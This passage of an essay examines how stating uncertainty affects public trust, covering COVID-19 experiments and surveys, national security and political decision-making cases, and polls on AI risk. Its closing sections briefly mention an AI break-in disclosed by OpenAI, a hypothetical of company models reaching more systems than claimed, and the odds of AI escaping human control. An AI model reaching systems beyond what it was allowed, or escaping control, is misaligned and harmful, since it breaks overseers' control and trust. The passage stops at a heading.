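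They also tested alarmist messages. Cornell University's *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020) gives the example of an article in *The Atlantic* that called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice". Messages in this style raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mainly among people who knew less about science. Dolan's *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* (2020) adds that messages acknowledging nuance and uncertainty persuaded people less than fatalistic ones.

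This is the strongest evidence from COVID-19 for the confidence view. But a phrase like "human sacrifice" is extreme as well as confident, so the 21% may reflect how bad the outcome sounded rather than how sure the speaker was. The figure also measures support for a policy, which can rise without anyone trusting scientists more.

One possible explanation for the disagreement over ranges is that the two teams asked different questions. Kerr and colleagues asked about the people who produced a particular number, while Kreps and Kriner asked about scientists in general. A reader who sees a wide range of possible death tolls may think the modellers are honest but still conclude that scientists know less than the reader had hoped.

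Nationality explains less than one might expect. Kerr and colleagues' sample included 702 Americans. The range made the figure seem more uncertain to them than to most other people, but it didn't reduce their trust in it by an unusual amount. Timing may matter more. The English questionnaire dates from 19 March 2020, and by May and June American politicians were arguing over the models.

Kreps and Kriner measured how that fight affected public support for models and science. When people read a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaged virus models, support for using models to guide reopening fell by 13%, and support for science in general also fell. Criticism from Republicans had little effect because people expected it, and it raised support for the models among Democrats. In such a setting, giving a range of estimates may look like a concession to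 the other side.

Kreps and Kriner's use of a projection also doesn't seem to matter much. Kerr and colleagues showed British participants a projection with an upper limit nearly double the estimate, and including the range did not reduce their trust in it. Another survey experiment, *Should We or Should We Not Include Confidence Intervals*, drew the margin of error on a chart of projected total deaths and found that it made no difference.

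People's existing beliefs offer a further explanation. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, proposed that stated uncertainty costs more trust when the evidence fits what a person already believes. Someone who is sure the virus is deadly wants a firm death toll, and a range looks like weakness. If the reverse holds for sceptics, the average effect depends on who is in the sample. Suppose a range costs 0.4 points of trust among believers and gains 0.4 among sceptics. In a sample split evenly, the average effect is zero. With 70% believers it is:

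0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.16

Two careful teams testing the same message could then get different results. But the Cambridge group's pre-pandemic experiments found that people's attitudes to global warming and immigration affected how much they trusted a figure, not how they reacted to uncertainty about it.

### When the figure turns out to be wrong

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) examined what happens when the facts change, which studies that question people immediately after one message can't show. In November 2020, the researchers asked 328 adults in the UK to imagine a government health representative announcing a vaccine on the news.

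Half of the participants heard a version that expressed certainty: "I can confirm that the vaccine is 60% effective." They also heard that the vaccine would "significantly drive down the infection rate" and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. The other half heard that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that there might be things nobody knew yet. They were told that it would "hopefully" reduce infections and that the government "may" be able to lift restrictions. Both groups then imagined looking up the best international research a week later and reading that the vaccine was nearer to 40% effective.

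After the announcement, both groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. After the bad news, trust fell sharply in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the certain version, leaving a gap of 0.34 standard deviations. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further, though that gap was smaller (0.20) and might be due to chance.

The true figure was 40%, outside the cautious representative's range of 50% to 70%, so both representatives were wrong. Kerr and colleagues discuss this trial and ask whether giving a range still protects trust in a speaker when the truth falls outside it. Here it seems to have done so, at least partly. But the cautious representative also explained why the estimate was imprecise and warned of unknowns, and Batteux and colleagues can't tell which of these features protected trust. The confident representative's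 estimate was also off by 20 points, while the nearest end of the cautious range was off by 10, so part of the extra loss of trust was a fair response to a larger error.

The participants only imagined that a week had passed, and people who wait a real week may forget what the official said. The participants also started out with little trust in the government's handling of the crisis, an average of 2.13 out of 5, and may have been quick to suspect it of misleading them.

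Batteux and colleagues review similar work in other fields and find mixed results. When people learned that a terrorist attack had happened and then saw the forecasts, they found forecasters who had admitted uncertainty more credible and blamed them less. Financial forecasters who hid their uncertainty lost trust when they were wrong, though investors did not withdraw their money. In a geological study, certain and uncertain forecasters did about equally well after an unlikely event.

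Dolan reports that Kreps and Kriner also linked reversals in scientific projections to lower trust in science. Kriner concluded that catastrophic messages can rally the public in the short term but do damage later, as new data overturn them. Nobody has measured both effects in the same people, so it isn't clear which is larger.

### Trust, worry and willingness to act

Some researchers simply asked people what they wanted to hear. Wegwarth, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications*, showed 2,011 Germans four ways of presenting pandemic figures such as deaths. The shares who most wanted the government and health experts to use each one were:

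| Form of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty in words and numbers | 32.3% |
| Uncertainty explicitly denied | 24.9% |
| Uncertainty in words only | 21.6% |
| Uncertainty not mentioned | 21.1% |

Wegwarth and colleagues conclude that most Germans wanted openness about uncertainty, and 54% chose one of the two messages that admitted it. But 46% chose a message that denied uncertainty or left it out, and a quarter wanted officials to rule it out. Education, age and skill with numbers did not predict which message people preferred. People who thought the government's measures were exaggerated were somewhat more likely than others to say that the message expressing the most uncertainty would persuade them to comply (39.4% against 33.6%). These answers are people's own predictions, which may not match how they would respond.

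Wegwarth and colleagues had expected people to avoid uncertainty, as they do in other settings. They suspect the pandemic was different because everyone could see that knowledge was changing quickly, and Batteux and colleagues suggest the same. If so, the effect of a shock depends on whether the public can see that experts are still learning, and people may accept "we don't know yet" more readily about a new virus than about a familiar one.

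Admitting uncertainty can also frighten people. In *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Han, Scharnetzki and colleagues (2021) gave each of 1,497 Americans one of five long messages about the disease. The basic message didn't mention uncertainty. The other four described scientists' uncertainty about how severe the pandemic would be, how it would develop and whether anyone could control it. One of these four added nothing else, one added that such uncertainty was normal and that nobody could know these things, one offered hope, and one appealed to concern for others.

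People who read only about the uncertainty were more worried than those who read the basic message, and thought they were more likely to catch the virus. Adding hope or an appeal to community spirit didn't help. People who read that the uncertainty was normal were about as worried as those who read the basic message (the difference was 0.10 standard deviations, which could be chance).

Han and colleagues say that this language neutralised the effect. Their data don't quite show that, since worry in this group was also not significantly lower than among people who read about the uncertainty alone. In an earlier experiment they ran about an imaginary virus, presenting uncertainty as normal made no difference. The idea still has a good theoretical basis, because in laboratory bets people mind unknown odds less when they learn that nobody else knows them either.

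This worry did not make people less willing to take precautions or be vaccinated. If anything, those who read about uncertainty were slightly more interested in a vaccine.

Petersen, Bor and colleagues, in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, found that telling people about a vaccine's drawbacks made them less willing to accept it but raised trust. More than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Candour failed if judged only by how many people get vaccinated, but officials who need the public to believe their next message may still consider it a success.

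A later survey suggests that a lack of candour can reduce trust. Of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, almost 35% said that scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, according to *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*. About 61% of those people felt that key information was missing, such as uncertainties and harms. These are respondents' own explanations, and they may have found it easier to blame officials than to say they had already made up their minds.

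### Trust over the course of the pandemic

Outside the experiments, trust in science in Germany rose quickly at first. *An anchor in troubled times* (Bromme, Mede and colleagues, 2022) reports telephone surveys of about 1,000 people each. On a five-point scale, average trust in science and research was 3.44 in September 2019, 4.00 in April 2020, 3.87 in May and 3.71 in November. By then, trust had lost about half its gain but was still higher than before the pandemic.

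The rise in trust in scientists was about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly seven times the effect that the bare remark had on trust in the source of a figure. Events moved trust far more than wording did, as the events view would predict, although the effects of wording might add up over hundreds of messages. Germans' trust in politicians' statements about the virus in April was also well above their trust in politicians in general the year before (3.24 against 2.52), and it also fell later. People often unite behind authorities early in a crisis, so the early gain doesn't show that people trusted scientists because of how they spoke. Trust rose most among educated Germans, and supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD were more likely to lose it as the pandemic went on.

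Finland had no general fall in trust. Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen (2024) ran five surveys there between April 2020 and March 2022, with 5,448 responses in total, and reported them in *Trust in scientific institutions and experts*. Trust in science stayed high. Trust in the national health institute's experts rose, while trust in university experts on COVID-19 fell slightly. The ministry of health lost trust early and later regained it. The surveys began after the pandemic had started, so they would have missed any initial jump like Germany's.

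The evidence from Britain is less consistent. *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (O'Connor, O'Connell et al., 2021) cites two polls. In one, 49% of people said in July 2020 that their trust in scientific experts had increased. In the other, the share calling scientists trustworthy fell from 62% in April to 49% in May. *Public views of coronavirus science and scientists* (Gooberman-Hill, Taylor et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,025 people in England in November 2020, on the day a second lockdown began and the week after. Respondents generally trusted scientific information about the virus less than they remembered trusting it in March, though they may have remembered their earlier trust as higher than it was. About half thought that public information had conveyed little or none of the uncertainty in the science.

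### When experts disagree

*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* distinguishes numeric uncertainty, such as a margin of error, from "consensus uncertainty", which is disagreement among people or data sources. In a 2020 review of experiments on science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that open disagreement among experts did more harm than a stated range, which usually did little or no harm.

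A likely reason is that disagreement gives the audience reason to doubt the experts themselves. If one epidemiologist says that a lockdown would prevent between 10% and 60% of deaths, the audience learns that the evidence is weak. If one says 10% and another says 60%, and both have read the same studies, at least one has misjudged the evidence, and the audience can't tell which.

Who raises the doubt also matters. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research that included caveats. They found the scientist who had done the work more trustworthy, and no less expert, when that scientist gave the caveats. Scientists may therefore gain trust by admitting a weakness before a rival points it out.

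According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, news stories that include expert disagreement usually make people think the science is more uncertain, and stories that put findings in context have the opposite effect. Much of this evidence comes from climate change and vaccine safety, where nearly all experts agree, so a story that features a dissenter misleads readers. Where experts are divided, readers who become less sure after hearing both sides have a more accurate view of the science.

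People may also get used to disagreement. Germans tended to agree that scientists' controversies over the virus were helpful, with average ratings close to 4 out of 5. In Finland, professors and doctors criticised the health institute early on for reacting too slowly, and in autumn 2021 the institute and the ministry argued over how strict the restrictions should be. Yet fewer and fewer Finns gave experts' contradictory views as a reason to distrust science. Perhaps people who watch a dispute for two years come to see it as part of how science works. Finns could also judge by results, since their country came through the pandemic relatively well.

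### What carries over to AI

The finding that giving a range does little harm probably applies to AI, with one large reservation. The range of 10% to 34% in Kerr and colleagues' experiment came from data on real patients, whereas a range for the chance that AI escapes human control comes from judgment, and the main doubt is how reliable that judgment is. Kerr and colleagues call this indirect uncertainty, and they did not test it. An honest speaker on AI therefore has to add that the range has a weak basis, which is close to the bare remark that the risk is uncertain.

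An experiment on climate forecasts, which also look decades ahead, suggests how the public might respond to stated uncertainty about AI risk. Stanford News (2019) reports that Americans trusted scientists' predictions of sea level rise more when the scientists gave a best and a worst case. Trust weakened when the scientists also acknowledged that unknown factors could affect the outcome.

Expert disagreement is a bigger obstacle. In spring 2020, epidemiologists argued about forecasts, but everyone could see the death toll within a week or two. Researchers who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and those who put it at 60% can read the same papers for years without finding evidence that either estimate is wrong, so audiences may never get the reassurance that the Finns did.

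The absence of daily figures also protects overconfident speakers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sounding certain gains a speaker 5 points of credibility, that being caught out costs 20, and that half of such claims prove wrong. If the whole audience learns the outcome, the average result is:

5 − 0.5 × 20 = −5

If only one person in ten ever learns it, the result is:

5 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = +4

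Certainty then works against a health official whose figures the newspapers check every day, but in favor of someone who predicts the fate of humanity in the 2030s. The speaker doesn't need much of an initial advantage. Participants in Batteux and colleagues' study gave the confident official none, and turned against that official only because the researchers showed them a better figure.

Statements about an AI incident are closer to the pandemic case. When a company announces which systems its models reached, investigators can contradict it within days, as research contradicted the claims about the imaginary vaccine. A company that says its models reached "only test data" and then has to admit they reached more will probably lose more trust than one that gave a range at the start and explained what it hadn't yet checked.

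## How officials use uncertain advice under pressure

Experiments on officials give only limited support for the hope that they handle uncertainty better than the public does. Ministers and generals might do better because they have staff to explain uncertain figures and have to act on them, sometimes within hours, whereas the public can ignore such figures in the news.

### Experiments on officials

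Intelligence agencies often prefer words such as "likely" to numbers, partly because they fear that a figure would look more scientific than it is and make leaders too willing to approve risky operations. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this fear on 407 national security officials at two military colleges, most of them American officers around the rank of colonel. The officials read about proposed operations and rated, on seven-point scales, their support for each one and for waiting for more information. For example, in a proposed raid to free three aid workers held hostage in Syria, some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others read that the chance was 65%.

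Average support for the operations did not rise in any group when uncertainty was expressed in numbers instead of words. At one college, where 199 officials read only about the raid, average support was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. At the other, where 208 officials judged three operations, numbers lowered support by only 0.10 points, which could be chance. Among 1,458 members of the public, numbers lowered support by 0.45 points.

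Some of this caution probably comes from how people interpret the words. The researchers converted "unlikely" into 35%, but an earlier review that they cite found that people usually take it to mean about 16%. An official who read that the raid was "unlikely" to hurt civilians may therefore have imagined about half the risk of one who read 35%. For officials who saw numbers, the chance of finding the hostages and getting them out alive was 0.65 × 0.80 = 52%, whereas the usual meanings of "likely" and "very likely" give 0.69 × 0.85, or about 59%. If officials read the words in the usual way, those who saw numbers were judging a more dangerous raid than those who saw words.

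President Kennedy misread advice in the same way before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, they wrote to Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report expected readers to understand "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

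Officials can be less accurate when they have to give their estimates as numbers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser also asked officials how likely various statements were to be true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had squared errors 14% larger than those who chose from seven phrases, because they gave more extreme answers. Their estimates were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 for the others. The worst forecasters accounted for most of the difference, and there was no significant gap among the better half. Training may help, since Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a study with 1,894 participants, found that two minutes of it significantly improved the judgments of national security officials.

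#### How policy staff learn from studies

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank or at their workshops. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Participants assigned probabilities to a range of possible increases in school enrolment from a programme, then did so again after seeing the results of new studies. Policymakers initially expected larger effects and gave narrower ranges than researchers, although they said they knew less about the programmes.

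A person who follows Bayes' rule moves only part of the way towards a new result. For estimates that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the share is:

share = (own uncertainty)² ÷ [(own uncertainty)² + (study's uncertainty)²]

Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 points, give or take 1, and a study finds a gain of 5. If the study's margin is also 1, the official should move halfway toward its result and expect 3.5. If the margin is 3, the official should move only a tenth of the way, to 2.3.

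Vivalt and Coville found that participants' estimates depended less on the margin of error than Bayes' rule requires, although this was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the test. They had clearer evidence that participants responded more to good news than to bad news. In a simulation, someone with both habits who read six studies would expect a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for a Bayesian, and their range of likely gains would be 31% too narrow. Policymakers were not significantly more biased than researchers or a sample of the online public.

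Participants gave more weight to precision when they divided real money between programmes. Those who saw wide margins of error gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to further research. Participants also judged precision better from the number of people in a study than from the equivalent margin of error. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues similarly found, in *How Research Affects Policy*, that Brazilian municipal officials would pay to learn research findings, and more for larger studies. Officials in several of these experiments responded to visible uncertainty by wanting more information. None of them was in a crisis, where collecting information could itself do harm.

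#### Elected politicians

Politicians also have commitments to defend. In Denmark, political scientists showed 889 city councillors a table of satisfaction with two suppliers of care for the elderly and asked which had done better. Anyone who worked out the percentages could see that one supplier had 83% satisfied clients and the other 75%. When the suppliers were called A and B, councillors' politics did not affect their answers. When one was called public and the other private, it did. Some councillors also learned in advance that they would have to justify their answer to somebody who disagreed, and members of the public did the same task. The estimated shares who answered correctly were:

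| | Table fully supported their views | Table fully contradicted their views |
|---|---|---|
| **Politicians** | 92% | 57% |
| **Politicians who had to justify their answer** | 98% | 44% |
| **Public** | 83% | 32% |
| **Public who had to justify their answer** | 81% | 47% |

Politicians read the table more accurately than the public did, but having to justify their answers widened the gap in their accuracy between welcome and unwelcome evidence from 35 points to 54. The same requirement narrowed the gap among the public, though that change could be due to chance. The effect on politicians came from those who had been in office for at least five years. In their written explanations, they tended to cite the figures when these suited them and local circumstances otherwise.

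This result weakens the idea that having to account for a decision keeps ministers open-minded. Accountability reduces the need for closure in laboratory volunteers, but experienced politicians may prepare for questions by finding better arguments for what they already think. Politicians might face worse consequences for a wrong answer in an election or a parliamentary inquiry than in a survey, so they could be more careful in a real crisis than these councillors were.

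### Why governments ask for one number

Even officials who would use a range of estimates well may never see one. Manski blames both the people who ask for advice and those who supply it. In 1988 the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him that a client needs a single figure and can't be given a range. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what proposed American laws would cost, told him in 2010 that Congress would be highly displeased if the office expressed uncertainty. Analysts also gain from supplying a single figure, because colleagues reward strong findings. Agencies that collect statistics have feared for decades that admitting doubt would endanger their funding.

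In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) predicted that a bill to replace parts of President Obama's health care law would cut deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It said its estimates were uncertain but gave no range, and the same kind of statement lowered trust in COVID-19 figures. Years earlier, the economist Alan Auerbach had written that for many tax changes, analysts could honestly report twice or half their official estimate. If the same were true of the health bill, the CBO could have reported anything from about $170 billion to $670 billion.

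Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) lists several ways unjustified certainty arises. "Conventional certitude" is a prediction that everyone accepts although it may be wrong, such as the Congressional Budget Office's figures. "Dueling certitudes" are contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions, each stated as if it were certain. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) finds both in American arguments about climate change. If one adviser tells a minister that AI is safe and another says it is out of control, the minister faces dueling certitudes, and neither adviser has said which assumption they disagree about.

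Manski considers three defences of giving a single number, one of which is that people can't bear uncertainty. He replies that the clinical disorder involving intolerance of uncertainty affects at most about 7% of people in their lifetimes. But people without a disorder also differ in how much doubt they can stand, as research on need for closure shows, and this weakens his reply.

Another defence is that everybody needs to use the same figure. Manski accepts this for some purposes, such as dividing seats in Congress by population, but he wants the people who publish the figure to call it an estimate and explain its limits.

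The remaining defence is that treating one scenario as the truth makes decisions simpler. It does, but it also rules out some good choices. In an invented example, a health minister learns of a new infection that has a 40% chance of being severe. Restrictions would cost 20 units, and a severe outbreak without them would cost 100. A test that takes a week would settle how severe the infection is, but if it is severe, the week's delay would do extra damage, D. The expected costs are:

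never restrict: 0.4 × 100 = 40

restrict now: 20

wait for the test: 0.4 × (20 + D) = 8 + 0.4D

If D is 10, waiting costs 12 and is the best choice. An adviser who reports only the most likely scenario, a mild infection, leads the minister to do nothing, while one who reports only the severe scenario leads the minister to restrict at once. A minister who believed either adviser would have no reason to run the test. Manski makes the more general point that someone who acts as if the answer is known will never pay for information or spread the risk between options.

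In the same example, the minister should restrict immediately if D is more than 30, even though the infection is probably mild.

### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

In March 2002, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for ministers, described its information on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". Most of the reports were inferences, because the Secret Intelligence Service had no agents with first-hand knowledge of the weapons programmes. In September the government published a dossier based on the committee's assessments. Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote in the foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 and found no stocks of these weapons.

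The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Committee of Privy Counsellors, 2004), the official British inquiry led by Lord Butler, concluded that the dossier had gone to "the outer limits of the intelligence available", though not beyond them, and that its language may have suggested firmer intelligence than there was (PBS, 2004). Blair had strengthened this impression by telling the House of Commons that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". The inquiry called the omission of the intelligence committee's warnings a "serious weakness" (RFE/RL, 2004). It also criticised the dossier for claiming that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes without explaining that the intelligence was thought to concern battlefield munitions.

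The dossier's missing context mattered as much as its missing caveats. According to Salon (2004), the intelligence service had received almost no new information from inside Iraq since 1998, and no recent intelligence would by itself have made Iraq a more urgent concern than some other countries. Readers could not have known this. Manley, a former weapons inspector in Iraq, argued in openDemocracy that publishing such assessments for the public without their usual caveats had almost guaranteed disappointment.

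According to the Acronym Institute's summary, Butler's inquiry found that politicians had not deliberately distorted the intelligence and that responsibility was collective. This makes the case more worrying for anyone designing a system of advice, because a caveat can disappear without anyone deciding to hide it.

In the United States, caveats about Iraq's weapons were lost both when the intelligence agencies wrote their classified estimate and when the public version was prepared. The classified National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, but it included dissents, notably from the State Department's intelligence bureau on nuclear weapons. The public version dropped many of the qualifying phrases. In July 2004 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that removing them had misrepresented the agencies'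 judgments to the public. It also found that most of the major judgments in the classified estimate were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports, and that the agencies had not adequately explained their uncertainty to policymakers.

The committee called one cause "layering", meaning that analysts based new judgments on earlier ones without carrying over the uncertainty. Suppose a judgment depends on three inferences, each with an 80% chance of being right if the ones before it are right. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. An analyst who treats the first two as settled will report 80%, and a minister who hears "very likely" won't know that the odds are about even.

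Restoring the missing caveats would therefore have solved only part of the problem, because the intelligence committee in London and the agencies in Washington both thought that Iraq probably had banned weapons. Even a faithful summary would have supported the wrong conclusion, though less firmly. Neither inquiry examined whether the two governments would have gone to war anyway, so the case shows how claims became more certain as they were passed to leaders and the public, but not how much this affected the decision.

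### COVID-19 in the United Kingdom

British ministers received epidemic forecasts indirectly. Modelling teams at several universities sent their results to an expert group on modelling, which agreed on a joint statement. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) combined that statement with other evidence. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, and Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, then briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson. At each stage people had to shorten the advice and settle on a common view.

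The process did not remove every caveat. SAGE's minutes for 16 March 2020 said that the UK might have 5,000 to 10,000 new cases a day, with great uncertainty, and that cases might be doubling every five or six days. A week later, SAGE estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three or four days. The difference matters enormously for the cost of waiting. Over one week, an epidemic grows by these factors:

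| Doubling time | Growth in a week |
|---|---|
| 6 days | 2.2 times |
| 5 days | 2.6 times |
| 4 days | 3.4 times |
| 3 days | 5.0 times |

A minister given the slower estimate would have thought a week's delay much less harmful than a minister given the faster one. The important uncertainty was about speed, so a caveat about the number of cases would not have revealed this difference.

Ministers said throughout the spring that they were "following the science". The phrase concealed that scientists, who could estimate how a measure would affect infections, had no special authority to say how many lost jobs or closed schools would be acceptable. It also concealed disagreement among the scientists, since outsiders heard only the agreed view. It made a political choice look like a scientific finding, so ministers could blame the scientists if it went wrong.

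By autumn the government was no longer following its scientists' advice. On 21 September SAGE put a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown on its list of measures to consider, but Johnson chose milder restrictions, and England did not lock down again until 5 November. When Johnson announced that lockdown, officials showed a chart that included one model's scenario of deaths reaching 4,000 a day. The scenario was already out of date, and the statistics regulator criticised the government for not explaining its figures openly. Officials had again left out caveats in public, this time in support of a measure that scientists had recommended weeks earlier.

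The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 report on decision-making summed up the response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a "lost month". The Inquiry thought SAGE had given good advice at great speed, but that ministers had limited its value by not stating clearly what they wanted to achieve. It estimated that about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England in the first wave if the country had locked down on 16 March instead of 23 March, though this figure comes from modelling and is uncertain. The Inquiry accepted that by 23 March ministers had no realistic alternative to a lockdown, but thought that earlier and milder steps might have made it shorter or unnecessary.

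Ministers waited partly because of doubt about the virus and partly because officials had argued that the public would tire of restrictions that began too early. The Inquiry found that this idea of "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in behavioural science. The claim should have come with more caveats.

### The case for a plain recommendation

Leaders could reply that a range of probabilities doesn't tell them what to do. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as saying that extreme uncertainty paralyses people in danger and that admitting to a guess is especially unacceptable when the stakes are high. The paper adds that giving a range with a forecast triples the number of figures to keep in mind. A minister with twenty decisions to make that day has good reason to resent the extra figures.

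But officials can't always tell from a recommendation alone how poor the best option is. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal asked President Obama for 40,000 more soldiers in Afghanistan, saying that this offered "the best prospect for success". Friedman and colleagues point out that he did not say how good that prospect was. The best of several bad options may not be worth choosing, and a president needs to know its odds of success to judge whether it is.

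Obama ordered the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound after hearing conflicting estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there. The CIA's deputy director put it at 60% and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). Obama later described it as "a 55-45 situation". The analysts' disagreement did not have to stop him. If they had all seen the same evidence, about 50% was a sensible summary, and the spread between their estimates mattered only if waiting was likely to produce evidence that would narrow it.

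So an adviser can give both a firm recommendation and honest odds. In the example of the new infection, an adviser who thinks a week's delay would do 50 units of damage can say, "Restrict today. There is a 60% chance that we won't need the restrictions, but waiting has the greater expected harm." The argument that delay also kills is a good reason to act on uncertain advice, but it does not justify making the advice sound certain. Whether the argument holds also depends on the case. In the weeks before the Iraq war, a delay would have given weapons inspectors more time to search.

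### Caveats lost and caveats used to wait

Officials can misuse uncertain advice in two ways. They can lose the caveats, so that a leader acts with much more confidence than the evidence supports, or they can keep the caveats but treat doubt as a reason to wait, without considering the consequences of waiting. Iraq and the Bay of Pigs are clear examples of lost caveats. The evidence that British ministers used uncertainty as a reason to wait in early 2020 is weaker, because bad assumptions, unclear aims and a slow government also delayed them.

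The evidence does not show whether officials in a crisis more often drop caveats or wait too long. Inquiries investigate disasters, so they miss the cases in which someone dropped a caveat without harm or a leader was right to wait. Lost caveats are also easier to detect, because an investigator can compare a secret assessment with the published version, whereas the reasons for hesitating may never be written down. To estimate how often each failure happens, historians would have to sample crises regardless of how they ended and compare what advisers wrote, what leaders read and when leaders acted.

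The two failures may also be hard to fix together. In the hostage experiment, officials at one college were much keener to wait for more information when they saw exact odds. An adviser who keeps the odds in the briefing may therefore make delay more likely, unless the briefing also includes an estimate of the harm from each day of waiting.

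## How AI shocks changed public belief

Two events in 2026 alarmed people about AI. The break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July was good evidence of what AI systems can do, but weeks later most people in a set of focus groups had never heard of it. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September reached an enormous audience, although insiders had been giving similar warnings for years. If people mostly learn from evidence, the break-in should have changed the minds of those who heard about it, but if alarm and repetition matter more, the resignation should have had the bigger effect.

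Polls only partly show how these shocks changed public belief, because Americans were turning against AI before either event and pollsters seldom ask the same question just before and just after a shock. None of the polls below compared responses to a claim that disaster is certain with responses to a claim that gives the odds of disaster.

### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google the following May to speak freely about the risks. In 2023, 46% of Americans polled by YouGov were concerned that AI might end the human race, according to *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion of the poll on the Effective Altruism Forum. The figure was 36% in late 2024, as MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports, and 45% in early April 2026, when YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 people.

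Polls of this size have a margin of error of about 4 points, so a change between two of them is clearly real only if it is at least about √(4² + 4²) ≈ 6 points. By that standard, concern fell after 2023 and recovered before either of the 2026 shocks. The polls start after ChatGPT came out, so they don't measure how much it raised concern. If it did, the effect wore off within two years, which doesn't fit well with the idea that frightened people stick with their first answer.

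People may also have meant much less by their answers than the headlines suggested. In 2023 YouGov asked how likely each of nine possible causes was to wipe out humanity. Among Americans, 70% said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to do so, 44% said AI was and 25% said an alien invasion was. The shares for the six causes with published figures add up to 304%, so the average respondent rated three or more causes as at least somewhat likely, even though only one of them could wipe out humanity. Most of these people can't have meant "more likely than not" by "somewhat likely".

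One reader in the forum discussion thought that the wording of YouGov's question about concern probably biased the results. Another compared the poll with a survey in which more than half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, and noted that Europe's green parties had not surged. People can therefore tell a pollster that the world may end without changing how they vote.

### Opinion before the July incident

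Other pollsters also found that opinion of AI improved after 2023 and then worsened. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in May 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year.

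People worried more about ordinary problems than about extinction. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In June, the Pew Research Center found that young adults' concern was still rising, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) links that concern to job losses.

Belief in an AI catastrophe was also common, though people could hold it without much commitment. In October 2025, Android Central (2025) reported on a Yahoo and YouGov poll in which most Americans thought AI would probably destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so more than one in ten respondents must have held both views. The two are compatible, since people could do terrible damage with a machine less intelligent than they are, but the overlap could also come from respondents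 agreeing with whatever the pollster suggested.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% did both, so about two-thirds of those who named AI did not think extinction was likely. They presumably chose it for other reasons, such as jobs.

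Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the results, feared that AI would become a leading issue only after a crisis. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States, would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. By this comparison, polls taken before a shock are poor predictors of what people will do after it.

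### The Hugging Face incident

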